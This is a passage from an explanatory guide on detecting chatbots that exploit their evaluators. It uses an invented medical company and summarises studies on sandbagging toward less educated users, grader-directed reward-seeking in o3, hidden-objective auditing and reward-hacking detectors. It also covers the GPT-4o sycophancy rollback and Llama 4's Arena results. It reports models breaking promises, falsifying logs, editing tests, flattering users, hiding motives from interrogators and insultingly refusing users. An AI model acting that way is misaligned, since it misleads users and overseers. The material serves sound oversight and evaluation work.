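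These numbers apply to each group of evaluators. Combining groups to save money can cost more. Suppose half the verdicts come from nurses, whose false positive rate stays at 30%, and half from lay raters, whose rate rises from 30% to 45%. The combined rate rises to only 37.5%, a change that takes about 620 verdicts per version to detect. Testing the groups separately takes about 160 verdicts from each, or 320 per version, and also shows which group the chatbot has learned to mislead. With four groups, however, there is a 19% chance that at least one will show a significant change by luck alone, so the company should decide before the test which groups it cares about and repeat any surprising result with new evaluators.

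## Testing whether the model acts on beliefs about its evaluator

A chatbot can mislead its evaluators without considering who they are. It may have learned to give everyone soothing answers, much as OpenAI's robot learned to put its hand in front of the camera. Another chatbot might give careful answers to people it believes are doctors and careless ones to people who seem unable to check them. This second chatbot is harder to catch because it does well in any test where the evaluators seem competent. To tell the two apart, a team has to change what the chatbot believes about its evaluators and see whether its answers change.

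### Changing who seems to be asking

The simplest test keeps the question fixed and changes only what the prompt implies about the judge. The medical company could put the same 500 questions to its chatbot twice, once after the words "I'm a hospital pharmacist" and once after "I left school at 15". Physicians would then count the errors in both sets of answers without seeing the introductions. They would count a wrong dose as an error, but not simpler wording for the school leaver. These introductions describe the judge only if users rate the answers themselves. If other people rate them, the prompt can mention those people instead.

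Asking the same questions twice makes fairly small differences detectable. Suppose the chatbot gets 10% of the questions wrong for the pharmacist and 14% for the school leaver, and that only one of the two answers is wrong on 12% of the questions. The 4-point difference then has a margin of error of 3 points.

Perez and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022. They told the models that the user was very educated or very uneducated, then asked questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They used the word "sandbagging" for giving worse answers to users who seem less educated. Their models were not public, and they didn't report the models' accuracy without a description, so readers couldn't tell whether one description had lowered it or the other had raised it.

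In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added a baseline with no user biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school science questions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse than the baseline when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native English speaker. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

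Some of Claude's drop came from refusals, which the study counted as failures to give the correct answer. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Such refusals treat users badly, but they don't exploit the evaluator, because they give the user no wrong answer to accept. The company should count refusals and errors separately.

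Newer models can show the opposite pattern. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking, in the words of twelve invented users, and counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer contained. Five of the models gave fewer facts to users who claimed expertise than to novices, while GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, averaging 4.2 facts for novices and 2.7 for experts. A model that gave less complete answers when users were unlikely to notice should have given novices fewer facts. The five models may instead have omitted facts that an expert, such as a lung specialist, would already know.

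This study counted omissions by matching terms and did not check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't contradict the earlier study. Its users also differed in several ways. For example, the 40-year-old expert was a lung doctor who had hidden his smoking for years, and the 40-year-old novice was an office manager who smoked a pack a day. All six models mentioned prescription drugs less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, which was probably appropriate because regulators have not approved those drugs for adolescents.

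### Other reasons for a difference

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that reward training may be partly responsible, since raters who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. But they did not compare models before and after this training, and there are other explanations.

Before any reward training, a language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so an ignorant reply may fit a text that opens with a caricature of an uneducated speaker. In the study, some of Claude's replies imitated the user's supposed broken English, which is some evidence for this explanation. The biographies, most of them written by a language model, may have made such replies more likely by exaggerating. Human prejudice in the training text could also contribute, as could safety training that makes a model reluctant to give technical information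 to someone who might misunderstand it.

Any irrelevant information can also distract a model. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that helps separate this effect from the others. It uses only questions with one correct answer, such as where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. Some of the users were people likely to ask the question, while others, such as an aspiring shipbroker, were picked at random from a large collection. If the shipbroker gets as many wrong answers as the school leaver, education is probably not the cause. The test also varied how trusting the user was. One user accepted anything on Wikipedia, and another demanded original documents. Varying trust is a better way to test for evaluator exploitation than varying education, because a trusting professor is easier to fool than a suspicious school leaver.

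The medical company can find out whether its own training contributed by running the test on the chatbot from before training as well. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of answers that contain an error:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User described as a layperson | 22% | 20% |
| User described as a nurse | 18% | 9% |
| **Difference** | **4 points** | **11 points** |

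Training reduced errors for both groups, but the difference between the groups grew by 7 points, which a team looking only at overall accuracy would miss. The difference could have grown for reasons other than exploitation, for instance if the training data contained more conversations with nurses. The planted-error audit allows a more specific check. If the chatbot is exploiting what laypeople don't know, the extra errors should be mostly of the kinds that lay raters accept and nurses reject. Errors that both groups catch should be about equally common for both.

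Training can produce a model that acts on beliefs about its evaluator. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that gave harmful advice to the gullible 2% of its users and good advice to the rest.

### When the model recognises the test

A prompt that describes the judge can also reveal that the conversation is a test. If the model detects this, it may fit its answers to its prediction of what a tester would want. The difference between its answers under the two descriptions then reflects that prediction.

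Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, ran into this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to measure reward-seeking, by which they mean how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, and a belief here is just information that the model has stored and acts on.

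The researchers first used prompts that combined a simple Python task with a note that the grader preferred one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Then they swapped the preferences. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks, so a model had no reason to choose one except to please somebody. They tested two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved early and late in reinforcement learning and before any safety training, and GPT-5.5, a later model that had been through safety training.

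Both versions of o3 favored the grader, so the prompts could detect reward-seeking, but they couldn't show which version had more of it. The early version favored the grader more when the note was in the system's or developer's instructions. When the note was in the user's message, which version favored the grader more depended on whom the grader disagreed with. The models also often ignored the note unless another instruction told them to think about it.

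GPT-5.5 was even less consistent. With the note in the user's message, it favoured the grader's style over users' by 40 points and over leadership's by 19. When the researchers added a short label suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug, it slightly favoured both users' and leadership's styles over the grader's. One transcript included the line, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

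The researchers argue against prompts partly because the results didn't show the rise in reward-seeking they had expected during training. That would be a weak argument alone, because the expectation could be wrong. The results also changed depending on where the same note was placed, which is stronger evidence. So if the medical company's chatbot makes as many errors for pharmacists as for school leavers, it may have no such bias, or it may have recognised the test.

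### Putting the belief into training documents

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning to give the model the information through training instead of in the prompt. This method trains a model further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat some claim as true. The model learns the claim much as it learned other facts from its original training text, so the test prompt doesn't have to mention it.

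The method has four steps:

1. Write two sets of documents. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. In the other, OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Each set has about 4,600 documents.
2. Train a copy of the model on both sets.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader rewards loops and leadership prefers comprehensions.
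4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is a difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with leadership. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

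The documents include a second authority because a model that learns only about the grader might reasonably conclude that users want the same thing. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that leadership would want to obey EU law, so it switched to comprehensions. When the documents put two authorities in conflict, the model has to choose between them.

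The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, and never show an AI model acting on those preferences. If they did, the model being tested could simply imitate that behaviour.

### What happened to o3

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3 from different points in the same training run. They tested three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it has little to do with programming style. For each version, the researchers trained 36 separate copies.

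Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and it can't complete its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

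| What the model had learned | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| **Difference** | **16 points** | **78 points** |

In log-odds, the differences are 0.7 and 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, gave a similar pattern.

Learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed how often the late version broke its promise, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. This result would be expected if the model already assumed that graders cared only about finished tasks. But the documents could also have made honesty more prominent in general. The researchers suspect that this happened with the early version, because it broke its promise less often after either set of documents.

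The model sometimes stated its motive in its written reasoning. In one run, the late version wrote that leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader ran tests, which would fail if the model kept its commitment. It then made the commitment and broke it.

### How far to trust the method

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and user was 81 points. On the three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the trained version had moved towards users.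 This is plausible, but it also means the method can identify the wrong authority when a model's preference is weak.

A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained separately. Both cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently become more responsive to graders in general.

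A low score is hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so a gap near zero on a new model could mean that the documents failed to instill the intended beliefs. Models also recalled the documents less reliably in complicated tasks. When the o3 versions mentioned the documents in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference rather than another authority's. That may itself be a sign of reward-seeking, but it weakens the flat results for the other authorities as a control.

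The additional training might also change the model in unintended ways, and the researchers did not compare the copies broadly with the originals. They did look for signs that the models doubted the documents, and in about 80,000 transcripts they found one in which a model suspected that the information might be a red herring. A more capable model could have doubts without writing them down.

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions without safety training. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes about its grader. We don't yet know how often this happens, or whether it happens in areas such as medical advice.

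### A version for raters' knowledge

These experiments changed what the model believed a grader wanted. The medical company instead needs to know whether its chatbot makes more errors of a certain kind when it believes its raters can't recognise them. The proposal below adapts the method to that question, but it would need testing before anyone relied on it.

The company could write two sets of documents about its rating panel. In the first, the raters have a table of maximum doses, so they catch dosing errors, but they know little about what causes diseases. In the second, they know about causes but have no table. Two copies of the chatbot would each train on one set and then answer the same patient questions, with no mention of raters. Physicians would count both kinds of error. With invented numbers:

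| | Raters miss dosing errors | Raters miss errors about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a dosing error | 9% | 5% |
| Answers with an error about causes | 6% | 10% |

Each kind of error is 4 points more common when the chatbot believes that raters miss it. Varying which kind the chatbot believes raters miss helps to rule out the possibility that the extra training made it more careless, because carelessness would make both kinds more common.

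Both sets of documents would need to contain equally good medical information, because otherwise one copy might learn more about doses. The documents shouldn't suggest that the raters' gaps are good or describe chatbots exploiting them. The company could add a control with documents about people who don't rate anything, such as hospital receptionists. It should also try the method on a chatbot that it has deliberately trained to exploit raters' gaps, to check that the test can detect the behaviour.

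In the original experiments, the model chose between single and double quotation marks, which any model can do. A chatbot can choose to make fewer dosing errors only if it knows the right doses, so the company should use questions that the chatbot usually answers correctly when it has no information about raters.

A difference near zero would not rule out evaluator exploitation. If training has taught the chatbot to give soothing answers to everyone, it will keep giving them whatever it believes about the raters, and only the earlier tests will detect the problem.

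### What models write about graders

Reasoning models produce written reasoning before answering, so a team can also search this text for remarks about graders. OpenAI reports doing this for o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 research post. The post defines metagaming as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the story the model has been given.

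Metagaming became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

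It seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. They confirmed only cases that an automatic search had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. Searching for particular words would miss many cases, because o3 came to use terms like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, which the researchers found only after a lot of reading.

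In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of transcripts at the end of reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released o3, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

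Models also act on thoughts about graders without stating them. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

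A remark like "the raters won't know this drug" would give the medical company good reason to investigate. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if the company has penalised them in training, because such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams of researchers investigated a model it had trained to pursue and hide an objective. The model had read documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it knew only from the documents, so it seems to have learned a general rule of doing whatever reward models score highly.

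Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the construction with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model for others to study. They trained it first on the documents, then on pairs of answers in which the preferred one exploited more of the errors. They again held out five errors, removing every example to which any of the five applied, but the training still made the model exploit those five more often. When they instead trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, the behaviour generalised less well to the held-out errors.

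Before the last stage of training, Claude, acting as an automated interrogator, could easily get the model to explain that it added film recommendations because reward models rated them highly. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of answers to such questions, in which the preferred answer revealed nothing. After that, the model almost never admitted its motive, even when the interrogator had the list of errors or wrote the first words of the model's reply.

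Two indirect approaches also failed on the replica. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it complete a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. They had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's original model, but both rates were close to zero on the replica.

The model's internal activity was more informative. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's reply. One of these also became active wherever the model exploited an error, whether it was recommending a film, urging people to vote or adding pointless decimal places. The same feature was active on the documents about reward models, which suggests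 that the model had connected its habits to what it had read.

However, the researchers knew what they were looking for and did not ask anyone else to find it. The same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor could easily have missed it. The documents may also have left an unusually clear trace of this objective inside the model. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried on their own model, which was not trained on such documents, did no better than chance.

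These results suggest that asking a chatbot about its motives is a poor audit if training has given it any reason to hide them. The medical company should give the auditor its chatbot's training data and, if it runs the model itself, access to the model's internal activity. An outside auditor who can only send questions and read the replies would be in the same position as the automated interrogator.

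### Detecting exploitation from transcripts

A company can also have another language model check its chatbot's transcripts for signs of exploitation. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking, their term for satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. They tested six inexpensive models without special training as detectors on about 5,000 transcripts from six of the datasets.

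The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, gave a randomly chosen case of hacking a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean transcript 96.2% of the time. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, did so 81.7% of the time and wrongly flagged 35% of clean transcripts. The four strongest detectors that covered all the data were almost perfect at spotting models that had rewritten the code that checks their work.

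The four strong detectors did worse on long transcripts in which a model uses tools over many steps. Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 80% of these correctly, compared with 96% of the others, and the other three detectors' accuracy was 11 to 13 percentage points lower. Much of the drop came from missed hacking, as the share that the four detectors caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The two groups of transcripts also differed in subject, length and labelling, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

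The model's written reasoning alone was a poor basis for detection. On a fixed set of 800 transcripts, Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked pairs correctly 97.7% of the time with the full text, 95.0% with the reasoning removed, and 64.5% with the reasoning alone. A much smaller Qwen model improved from 77.9% to 84.9% when the reasoning was removed. A team that changes its detector should therefore retest which parts of the transcript to include.

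The researchers trained the small Qwen model as a detector on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training improved its score on five of the left-out datasets but lowered it on the other from 86.9% to 72.9%. A detector that does well on familiar kinds of cheating may therefore miss an unfamiliar kind.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when exploitation is rare. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean transcripts, the lowest rate in the study. Suppose one in 1,000 of the medical chatbot's conversations contains exploitation and the detector catches 90% of those cases. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real cases and about 2,200 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Physicians could still find exploitation far faster by reading the flagged conversations than by reading conversations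 at random.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about the errors that matter most to this company. Only its multiple-choice questions cover telling users what they want to hear, and these results don't include those questions. In the rest of the data, an attentive reader can often see signs of the hacking, such as an altered test file or many needless superlatives. Wrong medical advice often shows no such signs, so a detector that shares the panel's blind spots will miss it too. Before relying on a detector, the company should test it on the wrong answers that its raters accepted but its physicians have already identified.

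## Deciding on release when evaluators disagree

When a new version of its chatbot is ready, the medical company will have approval rates from its panels, error counts from its physicians and perhaps doubts from its own testers. If these disagree, someone has to decide whether to release the new version. Two cases from 2025 show what can happen when users' votes carry the most weight.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

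In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

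*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then compared these in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

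This was the evidence before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some were concerned about its tone, and some felt it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

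The A/B test was less independent of training than it looked. It didn't rely on the people whose ratings had gone into training, but it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had just taught the model to improve. If users in general like flattery, a flattering model would score higher on both the reward and the A/B test. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. In both the reward and the A/B test, the users rating the answers had also written the prompts.

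The earlier version was not a reliable baseline either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the one OpenAI went back to. A company that compares each version only with the one before can miss a slow drift, so it should also keep an older version for comparison.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an optional early phase in which users could give direct feedback. That phase will help most if it collects written comments, because more votes like those OpenAI already had would probably have been favourable too.

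Later reports show progress on the tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, added an evaluation of emotional reliance on the chatbot.

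The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). None of these reports covers whether OpenAI has since held back a model because its testers objected.

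### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4 Maverick

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena and then Arena) ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the same kind of formula as a reward model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its Maverick model took second place on the LMArena leaderboard with a score of 1417, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the ranked model was an "experimental" version that differed from the one Meta had released. The released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published over 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, in which it gave longer answers with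 more formatting and many emoticons.

Willison (2025) reprints the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that the rules did not expressly forbid such versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

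In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be inflated by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse. To measure this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta.

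To test whether training on the site's data helps a model win there, they then trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. An LLM judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, the public benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from the site. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
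|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The evidence for this is limited, because MMLU doesn't test whether a model writes helpful answers. A model could get much better at answering visitors' questions without learning any new facts.

Arena's *Our Response* objects that the experiment can't show what would happen on the leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses no human votes, and that the two identical models' margins of error overlap. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each inflates the best score by about 11 points, and that this inflation disappears as new votes come in. As with the panel of nurses described earlier, though, new votes correct only for luck, so a variant that won by using emoticons would keep its lead.

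The operators have since changed the leaderboard. In 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they limited repeated prompts, filtered out people with unusual voting patterns, and began marking scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes came in. They also added separate rankings for the hardest prompts and for fields such as medicine, though visitors still cast the votes. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that lists a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Companies may still test several private variants, and Arena shares the conversations with them.

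### Taste or exploitation?

Neither case shows how much of the approval came from users' mistakes and how much from their taste. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often users approved of false or harmful answers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the old model. Their attachment suggests that they liked its manner, though people can like something that harms them.

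Style clearly affected Maverick's ranking. When Arena's operators statistically adjusted scores for formatting, emojis and tone in *Sentiment Control*, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the analysis can't show whether cheerful answers were also better in other ways, and people who enjoy a cheerful answer aren't making a mistake.

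Surge AI has more direct evidence of mistakes. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked, and in one case the winning answer had made up a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human-rated data, so it has a commercial interest in this result. To separate taste from exploitation in either case, someone would have to fact-check the winning answers, then see whether voters changed their minds when told about the errors.

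### When users approve and experts object

Suppose a new version of a medical chatbot gets higher approval from laypeople but lower ratings from physicians. The new version may make more errors that only physicians notice. Or its advice may be just as sound, and the physicians may dislike the simpler wording.

To find out, the company should ask the physicians to mark each error in the answers the two groups disagree on and explain what harm it could do. Other physicians should then check these findings without knowing which version wrote each answer. If they confirm few errors, an editor can rewrite the old and new answers in the same style without changing the advice. If the original physicians then rate them equally, they were objecting to the style.

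The company should hold back the release if the check confirms that dangerous errors have become more common, however much users like the new version. If the physicians only dislike its style, the company can release it.

OpenAI's testers had a vaguer objection, but the company could have tested it by writing 200 messages in which a user proposes a bad idea, giving them to both versions of the model, and counting how often each praised the idea. That would have taken much less work than the update itself.

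### Why users should not outvote experts

Pooling all the ratings can let the largest group of evaluators decide the release. Suppose 20,000 users report that the chatbot has improved by 6 points, and physicians who check 400 answers report that it has worsened by 3 points. The average weighted by number of ratings is an improvement of 5.8 points, so the physicians' findings have almost no effect.

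Collecting more votes doesn't remove an error that all the users share, such as not noticing that a dose is too high. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the operators found that voters favoured the answer on the left in one type of comparison. They corrected for this in their statistical model, because collecting more votes of that type would only have measured the bias more precisely.

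The company should therefore report the two results separately. The users can judge whether they understood an answer and whether it addressed their problem, and the physicians can judge whether the advice was sound, so an improvement in one result doesn't cancel out a decline in the other.

### When the experts are wrong

Experts can be wrong about a new version for several reasons. Physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues gave AI answers lower ratings when they knew an AI had written them. A physician may also be relying on an old guideline when the chatbot correctly follows the new one. And experts often can't judge whether an answer would help a patient who can't afford the treatment or take a day off work.

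The best protection is to require reasons that someone else can check. If a physician objects that "this dose is above the limit for children," a second physician can look up the limit. If the reason turns out to be wrong, the company should ignore the objection, even if it came from the most senior physician.

The testers were right about GPT-4o, but one case doesn't show how reliable testers' objections are. We don't know how often they feel that a harmless update is slightly off. Lambert notes that strange behaviour is common in new models and that it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong. If testers object to half of all updates, a single objection means little, so a company should record their objections and what happened afterwards.

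### When everyone approves but accuracy stays flat

Sometimes every panel, including physicians working quickly, gives higher scores while the reference judgment doesn't change. As the first section explained, the evaluators may be accepting more correct answers because the writing is clearer, or accepting more wrong ones.

The human test described earlier can tell these apart. If evaluators accept many more of the new version's wrong answers, the company should hold back the release even though the number of errors hasn't changed, because patients would probably believe more of them.

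The reference judgment may also miss a real improvement. A test of final diagnoses, for instance, doesn't measure whether the chatbot has become better at telling patients when to go to hospital. Physicians can check for such improvements by comparing some pairs of answers without a fixed list of criteria. If they can name the improvement and find no increase in convincing errors, flat accuracy is no reason to delay the release.

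### When one group approves far more than the rest

If users over 70 suddenly like the chatbot much more than anyone else, it may have learned to explain things in a way that suits them. They may also ask easier questions, or the result may be due to chance if the company compared many groups. Worryingly, the chatbot may instead have learned which errors this group accepts.

The company should first repeat the measurement with new people from the group. If the difference remains, it should run the paired-question test from the previous section, varying the user's apparent age. More errors for older users would justify holding back the release, even if the average over all users had improved. If the advice is equally sound for older and younger users, the difference is probably a matter of taste.

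A very small group may not show up in A/B test results at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 random users would include about seven of them. The company therefore has to deliberately test how the model responds to such groups, using conversations written for this purpose and checked by experts.

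### A release decision with numbers

False alarms also do harm, because they delay versions that would have been better for patients. The 17-point difference between Arena's two identical models shows how easily false alarms arise. Given the published margins of error, two copies of the same model would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

Suppose one in ten of the medical company's new versions is harmful and makes dangerous errors in an extra 2% of its answers. The other nine are good and make dangerous errors in 0.5% fewer answers than before. The company only considers releasing versions that users like, so it can't use their approval to identify the harmful one.

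Physicians check the old and new versions' answers to 400 questions. They count the questions on which only the new version makes a dangerous error, and subtract those on which only the old one does. The company raises an alarm if the result is 4 or more. If the two versions differ on about 20 to 24 questions, this rule catches roughly 80% of harmful versions and wrongly stops 11% of good ones. If 10 out of 100 new versions were harmful, the rule would stop 8 of them and 10 of the 90 good ones, so more than half the alarms would be false.

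The chatbot answers 100,000 questions a week. If the company releases a harmful version, it needs three weeks to notice and withdraw it, and patients get 6,000 extra dangerous answers in that time. If it cancels a good version, patients also get 6,000 dangerous answers that the version would have prevented in the 12 weeks before the next one arrives. The company could instead have physicians check another 600 questions over two weeks, which would correctly identify about 90% of harmful versions and about 90% of good ones.

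| Response to an alarm | Cost if the version is harmful | Cost if it is good | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release anyway | 6,000 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Cancel | 0 | 6,000 | 3,300 |
| **Check 600 more questions** | **600** | **1,500** | **1,100** |

Cancelling after the first alarm leads to the most avoidable dangerous answers here, and checking further leads to by far the fewest. If the second check also raises an alarm, the chance that the version is harmful rises from 44% to 88%, and the company should cancel. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 8%.

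The result depends on how quickly the company would notice its mistake. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within two days, but patients might not notice a wrong dose for months. If a harmful version stayed in use for 12 weeks, releasing it after an alarm would lead to 10,700 dangerous answers on average, compared with 3,300 for cancelling and 1,900 for checking further. If the second check took eight weeks, its average in the original example would rise to 2,600, about the same as releasing anyway, so the company should book the physicians in advance.

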